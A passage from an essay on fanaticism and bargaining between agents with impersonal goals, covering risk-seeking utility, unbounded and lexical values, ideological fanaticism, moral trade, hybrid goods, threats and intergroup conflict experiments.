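| x² | 0.32 | 0.57 | none |

Two agents with squared utility would together need 1.13 times the available churches to prefer a division to war. No division can satisfy them both, even though they agree about the odds, don't hate each other, and know that war will destroy a fifth of what they both want. A peaceful lottery for the whole province would satisfy them, because each would have an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.5. Fighting is also a lottery, but it is worth only 0.32 because it destroys part of the prize.

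As with Clifton's holy site, something would have to bind the loser to the result, since he has nothing and war is still worth 0.32 to him. Drawing lots for unequal shares doesn't help, because one side always gets half or less, and neither would accept less than 0.57 without fighting.

Squaring x is a strong assumption, but agents with a milder appetite for risk would also reject an equal split. If utility is x raised to some power, they reject it once the power exceeds about 1.47, or 1 if war destroys nothing. This is why Fearon had to assume that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse.

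A gambler can settle with a cautious opponent. If the gambler's utility is the square of its share of the churches and the opponent's is the square root of its own share, they can agree on any split that gives the gambler between 57% and 80%. The gambler gets more than half in any such split, and has trouble settling only with another gambler.

Risk appetite can come from how an agent weighs probabilities as well as from how it values outcomes. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) discusses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that separates the two. An agent might value churches linearly but give a 50% chance the weight of a 71% chance. It would then demand 0.71 × 0.8, which is again about 0.57. An agent that overestimated its chances as 71% would demand the same. With better intelligence about the enemy, the overconfident agent would agree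 to a settlement, but the others would not change their demands.

### Values with no upper limit

A side that wants churches in one province can win at most that province. Some goals have no such limit. An agent has unbounded values if, for any outcome and any margin, another outcome is better by at least that margin.

Suppose a settlement is worth s, while fighting on has a probability p of winning a prize worth V and otherwise brings nothing. An agent that maximizes expected value should fight on if pV > s, or equivalently if V > s/p. Since s/p is finite for any settlement and any nonzero chance of victory, an agent with an unbounded scale of value should fight on if the prize is large enough.

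A hypothetical small sect values each person it saves equally. A settlement would protect its 1,000 members. If the sect refuses, it has a one-in-a-million chance of converting everyone who will ever live, and will otherwise lose everything. It should refuse if it expects more than a billion people to live. If the chance were one in a billion, it should refuse only if it expected more than a trillion.

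An upper limit on how good an outcome can be prevents a large enough prize from justifying a fight at any odds. If the best possible outcome is worth M and settling safely is worth s, no prize can justify fighting when the chance of winning, p, is below s/M. A sect that thought nothing could be more than a hundred times as good as its members' safety would settle if its chance of winning were below one in a hundred.

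Philosophers often call a preference for such long shots "fanaticism". Calling it "expected-value fanaticism" avoids confusion with zealotry. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any tiny probability and any finite value, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the value for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same property recklessness. They show that anyone who ranks gambles by expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit.

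Unbounded values lead to conflict only if an agent believes that victory would bring the enormous prize, and a settlement can't provide any of it. Suppose the sect's rival could let it preach to part of the future audience. A guarantee of reaching two in every million people is worth twice as much to the sect as a one-in-a-million chance of reaching them all, however large the audience is. Agents with unbounded values can divide an enormous prize as easily as a small one, unless the prize comes only with total victory, as some people believe the kingdom of God on earth will.

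The enormous prize can also be a reason for peace. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that, in present circumstances, helping future generations to survive and flourish may also be the best way to pursue such prizes. An agent who cared above all about the distant future would then have an overwhelming reason to avoid a war that might end civilisation. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the thesis for losses as well as gains: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. An agent with this attitude might fight a hopeless war to reduce a tiny risk of its enemy's eventual triumph, or surrender a strong position because of an equally small risk of catastrophe, and we can't predict which just from knowing that its values are unbounded.

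### Whether it is reasonable to take the long shot

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One charity would spend it on bednets and certainly save a life. Another would spend it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future, so it has the higher expected value even if that chance is one in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that favouring the research conflicts with his own intuition, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

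Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the alternatives with an example. God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and he dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that he could have stopped after ten trades with a better than 99% chance of ten billion years. A conqueror who keeps staking his gains on a slightly riskier but much grander campaign is in much the same position.

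There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept every trade, which is recklessness. The second is to hold that at some point a slightly better chance matters more than any increase in the prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Most of the argument about timidity concerns its drawbacks, because timidity itself sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. A second ticket has the same chance of winning, but a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This looks like a great improvement. A third ticket raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998, and so on. After a thousand such improvements, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and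 otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent may have to prefer the original ticket to this one, and if so, must reject at least one of the improvements.

An upper limit on value also makes choices depend on unrelated things. If the world is already close to the limit, further improvements count for almost nothing. But as Beckstead and Thomas say, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty doesn't become trivial just because a lot of great things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

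Wilkinson argues this point with the example of the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who rejects long shots may be unsure how much good and bad the people there experienced, and so how much value the history of the world contains. He proves that if her uncertainty takes a certain form, she should prefer a long shot, because adding it to that uncertain history gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Yet she knows that if she spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned the truth, she would no longer prefer the long shot, whatever the truth turned out to be.

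Upper limits on value don't rule out all strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show an equally happy past, though historians can't quite dismiss a conspiracy theory that the past was dreadful. If the records are true, the world is already near the limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds much less value than helping a few people would if the records are false. A bounded view can therefore prefer a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true to one that helps everyone only if it is false.

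Recklessness has serious problems too. The St Petersburg gamble offers a ½ chance of 2 units of utility, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected utility is infinite, but every possible prize is finite. Someone who ranks options by expected utility would therefore give up any prize they won for another try at the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas prove that all reckless agents face a gamble like this, even if they don't rank options by expected utility. The only exceptions are agents who deny the very weak principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. In a war, a reckless agent might risk everything it gained from each victory to try for the next.

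Infinite prizes make matters worse. A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite prize to any modest prize he could have for certain. An infinite prize is better still, so he should prefer a tiny chance of that too. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that such an agent would have to spend his life pursuing minute differences in the probability of infinite value. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances for and against always cancelled out.

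Another way out is to ignore very small probabilities. But a fighter who ignores chances below one in 100,000 will still give up any finite settlement for slightly better odds of a large enough prize. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can put formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they have done for almost all of history. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that the intuitions against long shots are untenable in full generality.

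The debate doesn't establish that any real army or sect reasons this way, and Schwitzgebel is surely right that most people never have. But an agent that applied expected value consistently might, and the arguments suggest that pointing to an error in its logic wouldn't be enough to dissuade it.

Nor would doubt necessarily restrain it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who isn't sure which moral theory is true and deals with that uncertainty by maximising expected utility. If every theory she takes seriously also does so, and she never goes against a choice they all approve, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi says that her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

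u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

All the weights are positive, so if even one theory puts no upper limit on value, her utility normally has no upper limit either. She may then have to gamble as that reckless theory recommends, even if she thinks it is almost certainly false. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that the result could be a reason to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty.

### Goods that no payment can replace

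A good has lexical priority for an agent if no amount of any lesser good can make up for losing any of it. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. The agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected amount of that good, and considers everything else only to break ties.

Suppose two sides claim one shrine. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, but there is a 20% chance that the fighting will destroy the shrine, so each has a 40% chance of ending up with it. If both give the shrine lexical priority over money and their own lives, they will respond to offers as follows.

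- Neither will give up its claim for money, whatever the sum.

- Both will agree to draw lots if the result is binding, since a 50% chance of the shrine is better than 40%.

- Either would accept a 41% chance and pay everything it owned for the extra percentage point.

- Either would exchange this shrine for two others that it considered equally holy.

An agent that holds a good sacred won't give up any of it for payment in something else, but it can still accept bargains in the good itself, including bargains over its probability. It can also pay in other things to get the good. If only one side holds a shrine sacred and the other wants it for the pilgrims' money, they should settle easily, with the devout side paying a ruinous price.

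With many churches instead of one shrine, lexical priority leaves the range of settlements at 0.4 to 0.6, the same as for agents who ignored their own casualties. The two kinds of agent differ when the churches come in three indivisible districts, because agents with lexical priority can then reach a settlement only through a lottery, not through a payment.

Beckstead and Thomas describe the same pattern for infinite goods and call it generalized infinity obsession. Someone who has it prefers a higher chance of the infinite good to a lower chance plus any finite consolation. Ordinary unbounded values differ because they have exchange rates. A man who values each church at a million pounds, and values money linearly without limit, will sell a church for two million. But once he thinks an infinite good is possible, his recklessness about finite prizes commits him to the same obsession.

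Few people can have strictly lexical priorities, because almost anything a person owns could slightly improve the prospects of whatever they hold sacred. A man who calls a shrine priceless, but saves money for his daughter's wedding instead of paying for another guard, has put a price on the shrine. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that could build a paradise but spends nearly everything on a search for infinite value, even as the search becomes less and less likely to succeed. The society can't stop until it is completely certain that the search will fail, and it may never reach that certainty.

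Some people follow a stricter rule and won't hand over a shrine even to save two others, because they consider handing one over a betrayal. This rule restricts actions rather than ranking outcomes, so it forbids some exchanges that lexical priority would allow. Experiments on sacred values have to distinguish the two, since people who follow either will turn down money.

### Ideological fanaticism

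The three features so far concern what an agent wants and how it ranks gambles, while *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, describes a mindset. It defines an ideological fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain about facts and morals, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and is willing to use any means, including brutal violence.

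They treat these traits as matters of degree, and a person can have one without the others. A "Bayesian Nazi", in their example, would hold hateful views but revise them in response to evidence. The most dangerous fanatic, in their view, has all three traits.

Althaus and his co-authors distinguish ideological fanaticism from both expected-value fanaticism and strong moral conviction. An ideological fanatic is certain that he is right, whereas an expected-value fanatic may think his plan will almost certainly fail but pursue it anyway because success would be so valuable. Strong moral conviction is different again. Martin Luther King's views were radical for his time, but he remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

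They list five causes of war, drawn mainly from Fearon and the economist Christopher Blattman, and argue that ideological fanaticism makes four of them worse.

Fanatics may fight rather than settle because they are irrationally overconfident. When the Islamic State set out to establish a caliphate across Iraq and Syria in 2014, its budget was perhaps $2 billion, while the United States, which backed its opponents, spent hundreds of billions on its military. Religious fanatics often think God is on their side, and Marxists have thought history was on theirs. If only a narrow range of settlements is acceptable to both sides, even a small overestimate can eliminate it, so this argument is strong if the fanatics did misjudge their chances. But they may have known the odds and preferred to gamble.

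Althaus and his co-authors go too far when they argue that people who treat something as infinitely valuable cannot accept any concession. Such people would refuse money, but someone who gives a shrine lexical priority over other goods could still accept a lottery or an exchange of shrines. Only a stricter rule against giving anything up excludes both. Some people clearly follow such a rule. Jewish and Muslim fundamentalists have both assassinated leaders on their own side who were prepared to compromise over the Holy Land. Althaus and his co-authors also cite imperial Japan, whose government fought on after losing its navy, its air force and most of its supply lines, and surrendered only after the second atomic bomb. Its surrender suggests that there was a limit to the losses it would accept, though an extremely high one.

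Wars also happen because the people who choose them don't suffer the consequences. Fanatics who take power almost always set up an autocracy, in which the leaders can be safe while everyone else suffers. Sometimes the population is as eager as its leaders. Tens of thousands of volunteers from more than eighty countries travelled to join the Islamic State. In that case, leaders and followers have the same interests, and the danger comes from how little the followers mind harm to themselves.

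The exception is private information. Althaus and his co-authors speculate that fanatics' tolerance for risk might make this problem worse, but otherwise see no effect. Fanaticism could even reduce it, because a movement with a record of carrying out its threats can more easily prove that it isn't bluffing.

The last cause is the inability to make binding promises. Althaus and his co-authors think that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. If a fanatic threatens to kill you for heresy, you have reason to take him seriously, because fanatics have killed heretics before. But you have reason to doubt his promise to protect you in return for your help, since he thinks you are evil and deserve to be punished. Nazi Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 despite their non-aggression pact.

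A believable threat can prevent war by making the other side give in, but only if they also believe the promise it contains. "Surrender or I will attack" also means "if you surrender, I won't." People who believe the threat but doubt the promise gain nothing by surrendering, and may as well fight while they still can. Doubting only the promise is therefore more dangerous than distrust alone.

Althaus and his co-authors support most of this with historical examples and present it with some caution. Their examples also include fanatics who cooperated, as Hitler and Stalin did when they kept to their pact for almost two years. And fanatical movements contain people who aren't fanatics, such as opportunists, conformists and leaders who crave personal glory.

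### Impersonal goals without fanaticism

None of these features follows from having an impersonal goal. Someone who wants as many of his neighbours as possible to worship rightly may value each convert equally and know that the town has a limited number of people. He may be willing to give up a convert to mend the church roof, and he may suspect that the other church is right about infant baptism.

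All four can also accompany self-regarding goals. An heir who will go to prison unless he inherits the whole estate has little use for half of it, so he is willing to gamble. The devil's customer wants more years for himself. A duellist may put his own honour above any sum of money. Even ideological fanaticism may have a selfish motive. Althaus and his co-authors cite interviews suggesting that many failed suicide bombers literally believed in heaven and hell and acted accordingly. To the extent that such a man wants paradise for himself, he is more like an heir to an infinite estate than a believer who wants the town to worship rightly.

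But impersonal goals make some of these features more likely. A person can only enjoy so much wealth, so his utility usually flattens as his share grows. If he wants to save lives, the thousandth life seems to matter as much as the first, and utilitarianism, for example, values lives this way. In the war over churches, replacing square-root utility with linear utility narrows the range of settlements from 0.6 to 0.2. Some range remains because a believer with linear utility still isn't risk-seeking.

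A linear impersonal goal has no upper limit if there is no limit to how many lives there could be. One of the better arguments against taking long shots applies mainly to selfish people. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we live only once, and so can't repeat a gamble often enough for the rare win to make up for all the losses. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for someone who cares how his own life goes. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, and if enough of them take long shots, a few should succeed, so someone who doesn't care who succeeds has less reason to refuse.

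There is no comparable reason to expect an impersonal goal to come with lexical priority, certainty or hatred. Althaus and his co-authors observe that many ideological fanatics will die for their cause, which distinguishes them from people who are merely cruel and self-centred. King was also prepared to die for his cause, but he still looked for allies among people who disagreed with him.

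## When impersonal goals make agreement easier

Two people who want the same thing for the world, and nothing for themselves, have no reason to cheat each other. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed this for the prisoner's dilemma in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately about a joint crime. If both keep silent, each gets two years in prison, and if both confess, each gets ten. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Whatever the other does, each suspect saves himself two years by confessing, so two selfish suspects both confess and serve ten years instead of two.

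Suppose instead that the suspects don't mind who goes to prison, and only want their combined sentence to be as short as possible. Confessing still takes two years off a man's own sentence, but it adds ten to the other man's, so both keep silent.

Parfit's argument applies to any aim that a group shares. When the members together produce the best outcome they can by the standard of that aim, each one who helped has done the most he could for it, because nobody could have improved the outcome by acting differently. So, unlike the selfish suspects, they never have to stop pursuing their aim in order to achieve it.

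A common aim doesn't guarantee the best outcome. Parfit describes a case in which two allies reach only the third-best outcome. Neither can improve it alone, though they could do better if both acted differently. They need to communicate, but they don't need anyone to enforce an agreement. His argument also assumes that each person finds the most useful act, and allies who disagree about the facts may still hinder each other.

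None of this promotes peace between camps. Parfit's other examples include soldiers who are each safer if they run, but more of them die if they all run. Soldiers who cared only about the cause would not have that problem, which might make them harder for their enemies to defeat.

### The same dilemma between two causes

Suppose a teacher wants to save a forest, a forester wants children to learn to read, and each has a free year to give. If they work for their own causes, both are amateurs, and the teacher saves 10 hectares while the forester teaches 10 children. If they use their professional skills for each other's causes instead, the forester saves 30 hectares and the teacher teaches 30 children.

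| | The forester works for literacy | The forester works for the forest |
|---|---|---|
| **The teacher works for the forest** | 10 hectares, 10 children | 40 hectares, 0 children |
| **The teacher works for literacy** | 0 hectares, 40 children | 30 hectares, 30 children |

If both wanted the largest total of hectares and children, each would work for the other's cause, since that adds 30 to the total instead of 10. But the teacher cares only about hectares, and the forester only about children. Whatever the other does, she saves 10 more hectares by working for the forest herself, and he teaches 10 more children by teaching instead of working for the forest. Although neither is selfish, they end up in the top left-hand corner with a third of what they could have had.

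Parfit says that a theory can defeat itself in this way if it gives different people different aims. His main example is self-interest, but the result in the table requires only that the aims differ. The two people here have different goals, even though each goal is agent-neutral on its own.

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the point with a more extreme pair, humans and a machine that wants only paperclips. If the humans refuse to cooperate, they save a billion more lives and the machine loses two paperclips. Yudkowsky complains that the textbook story leads students to read the payoffs as money or years in prison, though they should include everything a player cares about. Someone who already puts a billion lives first won't cooperate with the machine just because he becomes less selfish.

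Still, agents in a prisoner's dilemma have reason for hope, because both prefer another outcome to the one they are heading for. If their goals were fully opposed, no outcome would be better for both. The teacher and the forester can triple their results if they find a way to make each other keep an agreement.

### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015) named such bargains in *Moral Trade*. He defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views", and calls it pure if both parties think the result morally better. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign aren't engaged in moral trade, even if their directors disagree about ethics, because they would have swapped without that disagreement.

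In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor but eats meat because it is convenient. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but by accepting a small inconvenience he gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor. Victoria wouldn't have given that much to fight poverty alone, but the trade roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the trade is well worth what they give up.

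His second example is closer to a real conflict. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to the campaign for it. An onlooker points out that the donations will cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam instead. They still hold opposite views on gun control, but the bargain works because they both also support Oxfam.

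The bargain can also make sense when both donors are fairly overconfident. If each thinks that his or her own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each will value the two donations together as much as a single $500 donation to his or her own side. Each should still prefer the deal if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for that side's campaign.

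Voters made such deals in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, using websites to exchange votes across state lines. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state would vote for Al Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader in return. A federal appeals court later declared the practice legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to match donations to one main party with donations to the other and send the money to charity instead. It closed before anyone could complete a trade, apparently because its founder couldn't get clear advice on election law.

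This is a short list considering how much money opposed campaigns spend. Tomasik (2013) lists possible reasons in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Each side may overrate its own campaigners, or want to appear confident in them. Opposed organisations may also do other useful work, such as Planned Parenthood's medical services. Some donors may give to show which side they are on, a partly self-regarding purpose that cancelling the donation would defeat. The rarity of moral trade could therefore mean that impersonal goals don't lead people to trade, or that fewer people have such goals than say they do.

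### The ecologists and the animal welfarists

In Tomasik's own example, deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. The two groups are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything.

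Each side scores total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each.

Tomasik then imagines a compromise that removes 60% of the suffering wild animals. The welfarists first remove the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species, and they add lifelike robots and simulated wilderness in which nothing suffers. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning. Both sides would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

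The extra 10 points come entirely from the difference in the two sides' priorities. The ecologists and the welfarists would each give up first what matters least to them, and some of that matters most to the other side. Tomasik's race destroys nothing, whereas in the war over a province's churches, two linear sides that ignored their own casualties gained from peace only because it saved churches.

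To work out where a bargain might fall, Tomasik uses a formula for the best available compromises. If W is the value of a deal to the welfarists and E its value to the ecologists, then

E = 100 − W²/100

If the curve were the straight line E = 100 − W, each point one side gained would be a point the other lost. The curve bulges above that line, so when a side that already has most of what it wants makes its first concessions, it loses fewer points than the other side gains.

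Now suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Racing is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, and neither side will accept a deal worth less to it than that. Many deals on the curve satisfy both conditions. The Nash bargaining solution selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over racing.

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain over 20 | Ecologists' gain over 80 | Product of gains |
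|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.2 | 6 | 13.2 | 79 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 14 | 8.4 | 118 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

The product is highest when the welfarists get 33.3 and the ecologists get 88.9. With equal power, the same formula gives about 61 and 63. The welfarists lose nearly half of what they would have got with equal power, but they still have a strong reason to deal, because they get two thirds more than they could expect from the race. The ecologists get only a ninth more than they could expect from it.

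The numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured such a curve. Tomasik mentions one reason the curve may not always bulge so far. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to know that there were predators in his woods, even if he never saw them, and said he would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". The more ecologists feel as he does, the less the robots and simulations are worth as concessions. The parties may also fail to reach Nash's solution. Tomasik points out that if one side firmly demands any of the deals between the two extremes, the other does best to accept, so the parties have many possible deals to haggle over.

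### Letting someone else do it

Selfish people also trade when their priorities differ, as in Ord's example of two children who would each prefer the other's packed lunch. But agents with impersonal goals, unlike selfish ones, don't care who achieves the goal or who gets to see it achieved.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, typically don't care who brings about a good outcome. Ord infers that they should see a lot of potential in moral trade. An ecologist who only wants the wetlands preserved can let the welfarists own them, staff them and take the credit, if that works, but a king who wants to rule can't accept an arrangement under which someone else rules well. Many quarrels over office and command should therefore be easier to settle between people who want only the result.

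An agent with impersonal goals can also make concessions in return for benefits so distant in place or time that a selfish agent would consider them worthless. The ecologist might give up a good deal for a forest that will be standing on another continent after she dies, while an heir would give up nothing for a house that a stranger will receive in another century. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models an extreme case, in which agents cooperate across parts of the universe so remote that neither can affect the other. If they reason alike, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere cooperate too, and each can then gain by its own values from what the others do. The idea is very speculative, and only agents who value outcomes they will never observe could gain from it.

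Handing over control requires trust, though, and impersonal goals can make an agent harder to trust. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it won't harm anyone's reputation, then under most forms of consequentialism it is wrong for the consequentialist to keep his side. Once Paul has given up meat for good, Victoria's 1% might do more for animals than for the poor, so by her own standards she should perhaps redirect it. Someone who believes that lying and breaking promises are always wrong is a safer partner.

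Ord suggests that both sides put money into escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. This should work even on people who want nothing for themselves, as long as their cause could use the money. The harder problem is what he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Paul himself may not know whether he would have, and a contract can't settle the question.

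### Hybrid goods and the worshippers of different gods

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that moral trade could bring enormous gains in a very rich future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

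Sometimes the same resources can almost fully satisfy both sides' views, so the two sides don't have to divide the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views resource-compatible. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. In a cruder example from Tomasik, one agent wants as many staples as possible and another wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone designs a staple that can hold a paperclip, the staple-maker can offer to put paperclips in its staples in return for more of the metal.

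Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about views that are linear in resources and care as much about the distant future as about the present. Agents with such views can't give up resources without a proportional loss, because the last galaxy matters to them as much as the first. They also gain nothing from replacing a gamble with a guaranteed share of the same expected value. Tomasik accepts that if one risk-neutral agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, neither strictly gains from compromise unless there is an option like the hollow staple.

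A little arithmetic shows how good a hybrid has to be. Suppose that a unit of resources spent on it yields a fraction a of what the first side could have achieved with that unit, and a fraction b of what the second could have. If the sides spend a share h of all resources on the hybrid and divide the rest, their scores add up to

h(a + b) + (1 − h) = 1 + h(a + b − 1)

Without the hybrid, the scores add up to 1 however the two sides divide things, so both can gain only if a + b is more than 1. The blissful sages might score 0.9 on each view, for a total of 1.8. A staple that holds a paperclip scores 1 for the staple-maker and something above zero for the other side. But a compromise that each side thinks is 40% as good as what it wants totals only 0.8, and they would do better to divide things and pursue their own goals separately.

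Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this kind of thinking to two worshippers. Annie and Bob both care about spiritual worship, but they worship different gods and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob each probably have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other, even though they look like natural partners. Annie could build her temple where there are no trees to fell, which is a small concession for her and pleases Claudia a lot, and Claudia doesn't mind which god people worship there. Annie can't make Bob a comparable offer, because everything she has that he wants is something she also wants for the same purpose.

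This resembles Simmel's observation that Lutherans and Reformed found it easier to side with the Papists than with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill also refer to a "narcissism of small differences". But their explanation doesn't quite fit Simmel's case, since the Papists wanted the same pulpits for their own doctrine. It would better explain a sect that got on well with merchants, or with a prince who had no interest in theology.

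Linear agents can still trade if they need different things. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side needs planets for their iron and carbon while the other needs stars for their energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that groups may differ over which places they value or how soon they want results. They are pessimistic about two views that each have one very particular best use for the same resources, but they don't claim the same of every linear pair.

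Wealth may make the problem worse. Most people want some things they can have enough of and others they can't. As they grow richer, they satisfy the first kind of desire and spend what remains on the second. A bargain that would have satisfied both sides when they were poor may not satisfy them once they are rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the remaining desires would all be moral, because someone could want to collect galaxies the way people collect coins. They estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their fortunes could yield.

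### Threats

Threats of violence are unlikely to sway an agent who doesn't care about his own safety, but an enemy can threaten what he does care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If he complies, he has fewer resources for his cause, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

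To extort money from a selfish man, Alice has to be able to harm him, his family or his property. She can extort money from Bob by threatening any animal, and the wider his concern, the more she can threaten. An impersonal agent can accept benefits he will never see because he cares about more than his own life, but this also makes him vulnerable to threats against things far away from him.

Ord discusses a milder version of the problem. A man with no qualms about eating meat might start eating it so that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord isn't very worried, because if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. That reply is reasonable for offers, but it doesn't help with threats, because the extortioner opens the negotiation.

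Losses from carrying out threats could exceed the gains from trade, even if only a small share of resources went into them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and that some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. Conscientious people may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. A legal system that banned extortion would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would agree to one or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the question in depth, and that there is little public writing about it, partly because writers fear giving people ideas.

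### Which conflicts leave room for a deal

Tomasik suggests treating a set of values as a list of weights. Suppose a Lutheran and a Calvinist dispute control of both the town's church and its school. The Lutheran gives his side's control of the church a weight of 3 and its control of the school a weight of 1, while the Calvinist's weights are the reverse. Each issue alone is zero-sum. If they fight over both with even odds, each can expect 2 points out of 4, but if the Lutheran takes the church and the Calvinist takes the school, each gets 3.

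The deal depends on the two men caring about the church and the school to different degrees. If both gave the church 3 and the school 1, whoever took the school would be worse off than if he had fought, and no other division would leave both of them better off. In general, if the world can change in any direction, some change will please both sides unless one side's weights are the other's with all the signs reversed. Few people's values are that opposed. More often, agreement fails because the world can't change in a direction that would please both sides. If only the church is in dispute, and neither man has anything else that the other wants, their different feelings about schools can't help them reach a deal.

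A deal is also easier to reach if one side's goal takes few resources to satisfy. Tomasik describes an egoist who only wants one immortal copy of herself. She would have almost no chance of winning a race for the whole universe, but the winner could grant her wish while giving up very little, and she would give up her small chance of victory in return. Her case counts against the idea that selflessness in itself makes people easier to satisfy, since a person's wants for herself are usually more limited than her wants for the world. But some impersonal goals are just as limited. A conservationist who wants to preserve one particular forest will let farmers have the rest of the county, while one who wants as much forest as possible will contest every field.

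## Laboratory games: fighting for oneself and fighting for the group

Economists and psychologists have paid volunteers to play games in which one group can harm another, partly to find out whether selfish or unselfish motives cause more conflict. Games played for small sums are very different from religious wars, but an experimenter, unlike a historian, can decide who profits from the fighting.

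The unselfish motive in these games is usually parochial altruism, which means sacrifice for one's own group joined with hostility to other groups.

### The intergroup prisoner's dilemma

Many of the experiments use a game called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. In a version with invented payoffs, there are two groups of three players. Each player starts with 10 coins and can keep each coin or put it into her group's fund. For every coin in the fund, each member of her group gets half a coin, and each member of the other group loses half a coin.

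A contributor gets back only half of what she puts in, so a selfish player keeps everything. But the contributor's group gains, because it receives a coin and a half for each coin she gives up. If all six players contribute everything, each collects 15 coins from her own group's fund and loses 15 to the other group's fund. They all end up with nothing, but would have had 10 coins each if no one had contributed.

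People contribute anyway. Weisel and Zultan report that players in a 1994 experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef contributed about twice as much as in an ordinary dilemma with one group and nobody to harm. They point out that adding a rival group both puts the player's own group under threat and means that her contributions hurt someone. Players could therefore have contributed more to defend their own group, to harm the other, or both.

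Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, describe a player's preferences with a short formula:

u = x + αx_i + γx_o

Here x is her own payoff, x_i is the payoff of a member of her group, and x_o is that of a member of the other group. The weights α and γ say how much she cares about each. In the game above, contributing a coin costs her half a coin, gives half a coin to each of two comrades, and takes half a coin from each of three opponents. If the weights apply to each person separately, she contributes when

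α − 1.5γ > 0.5

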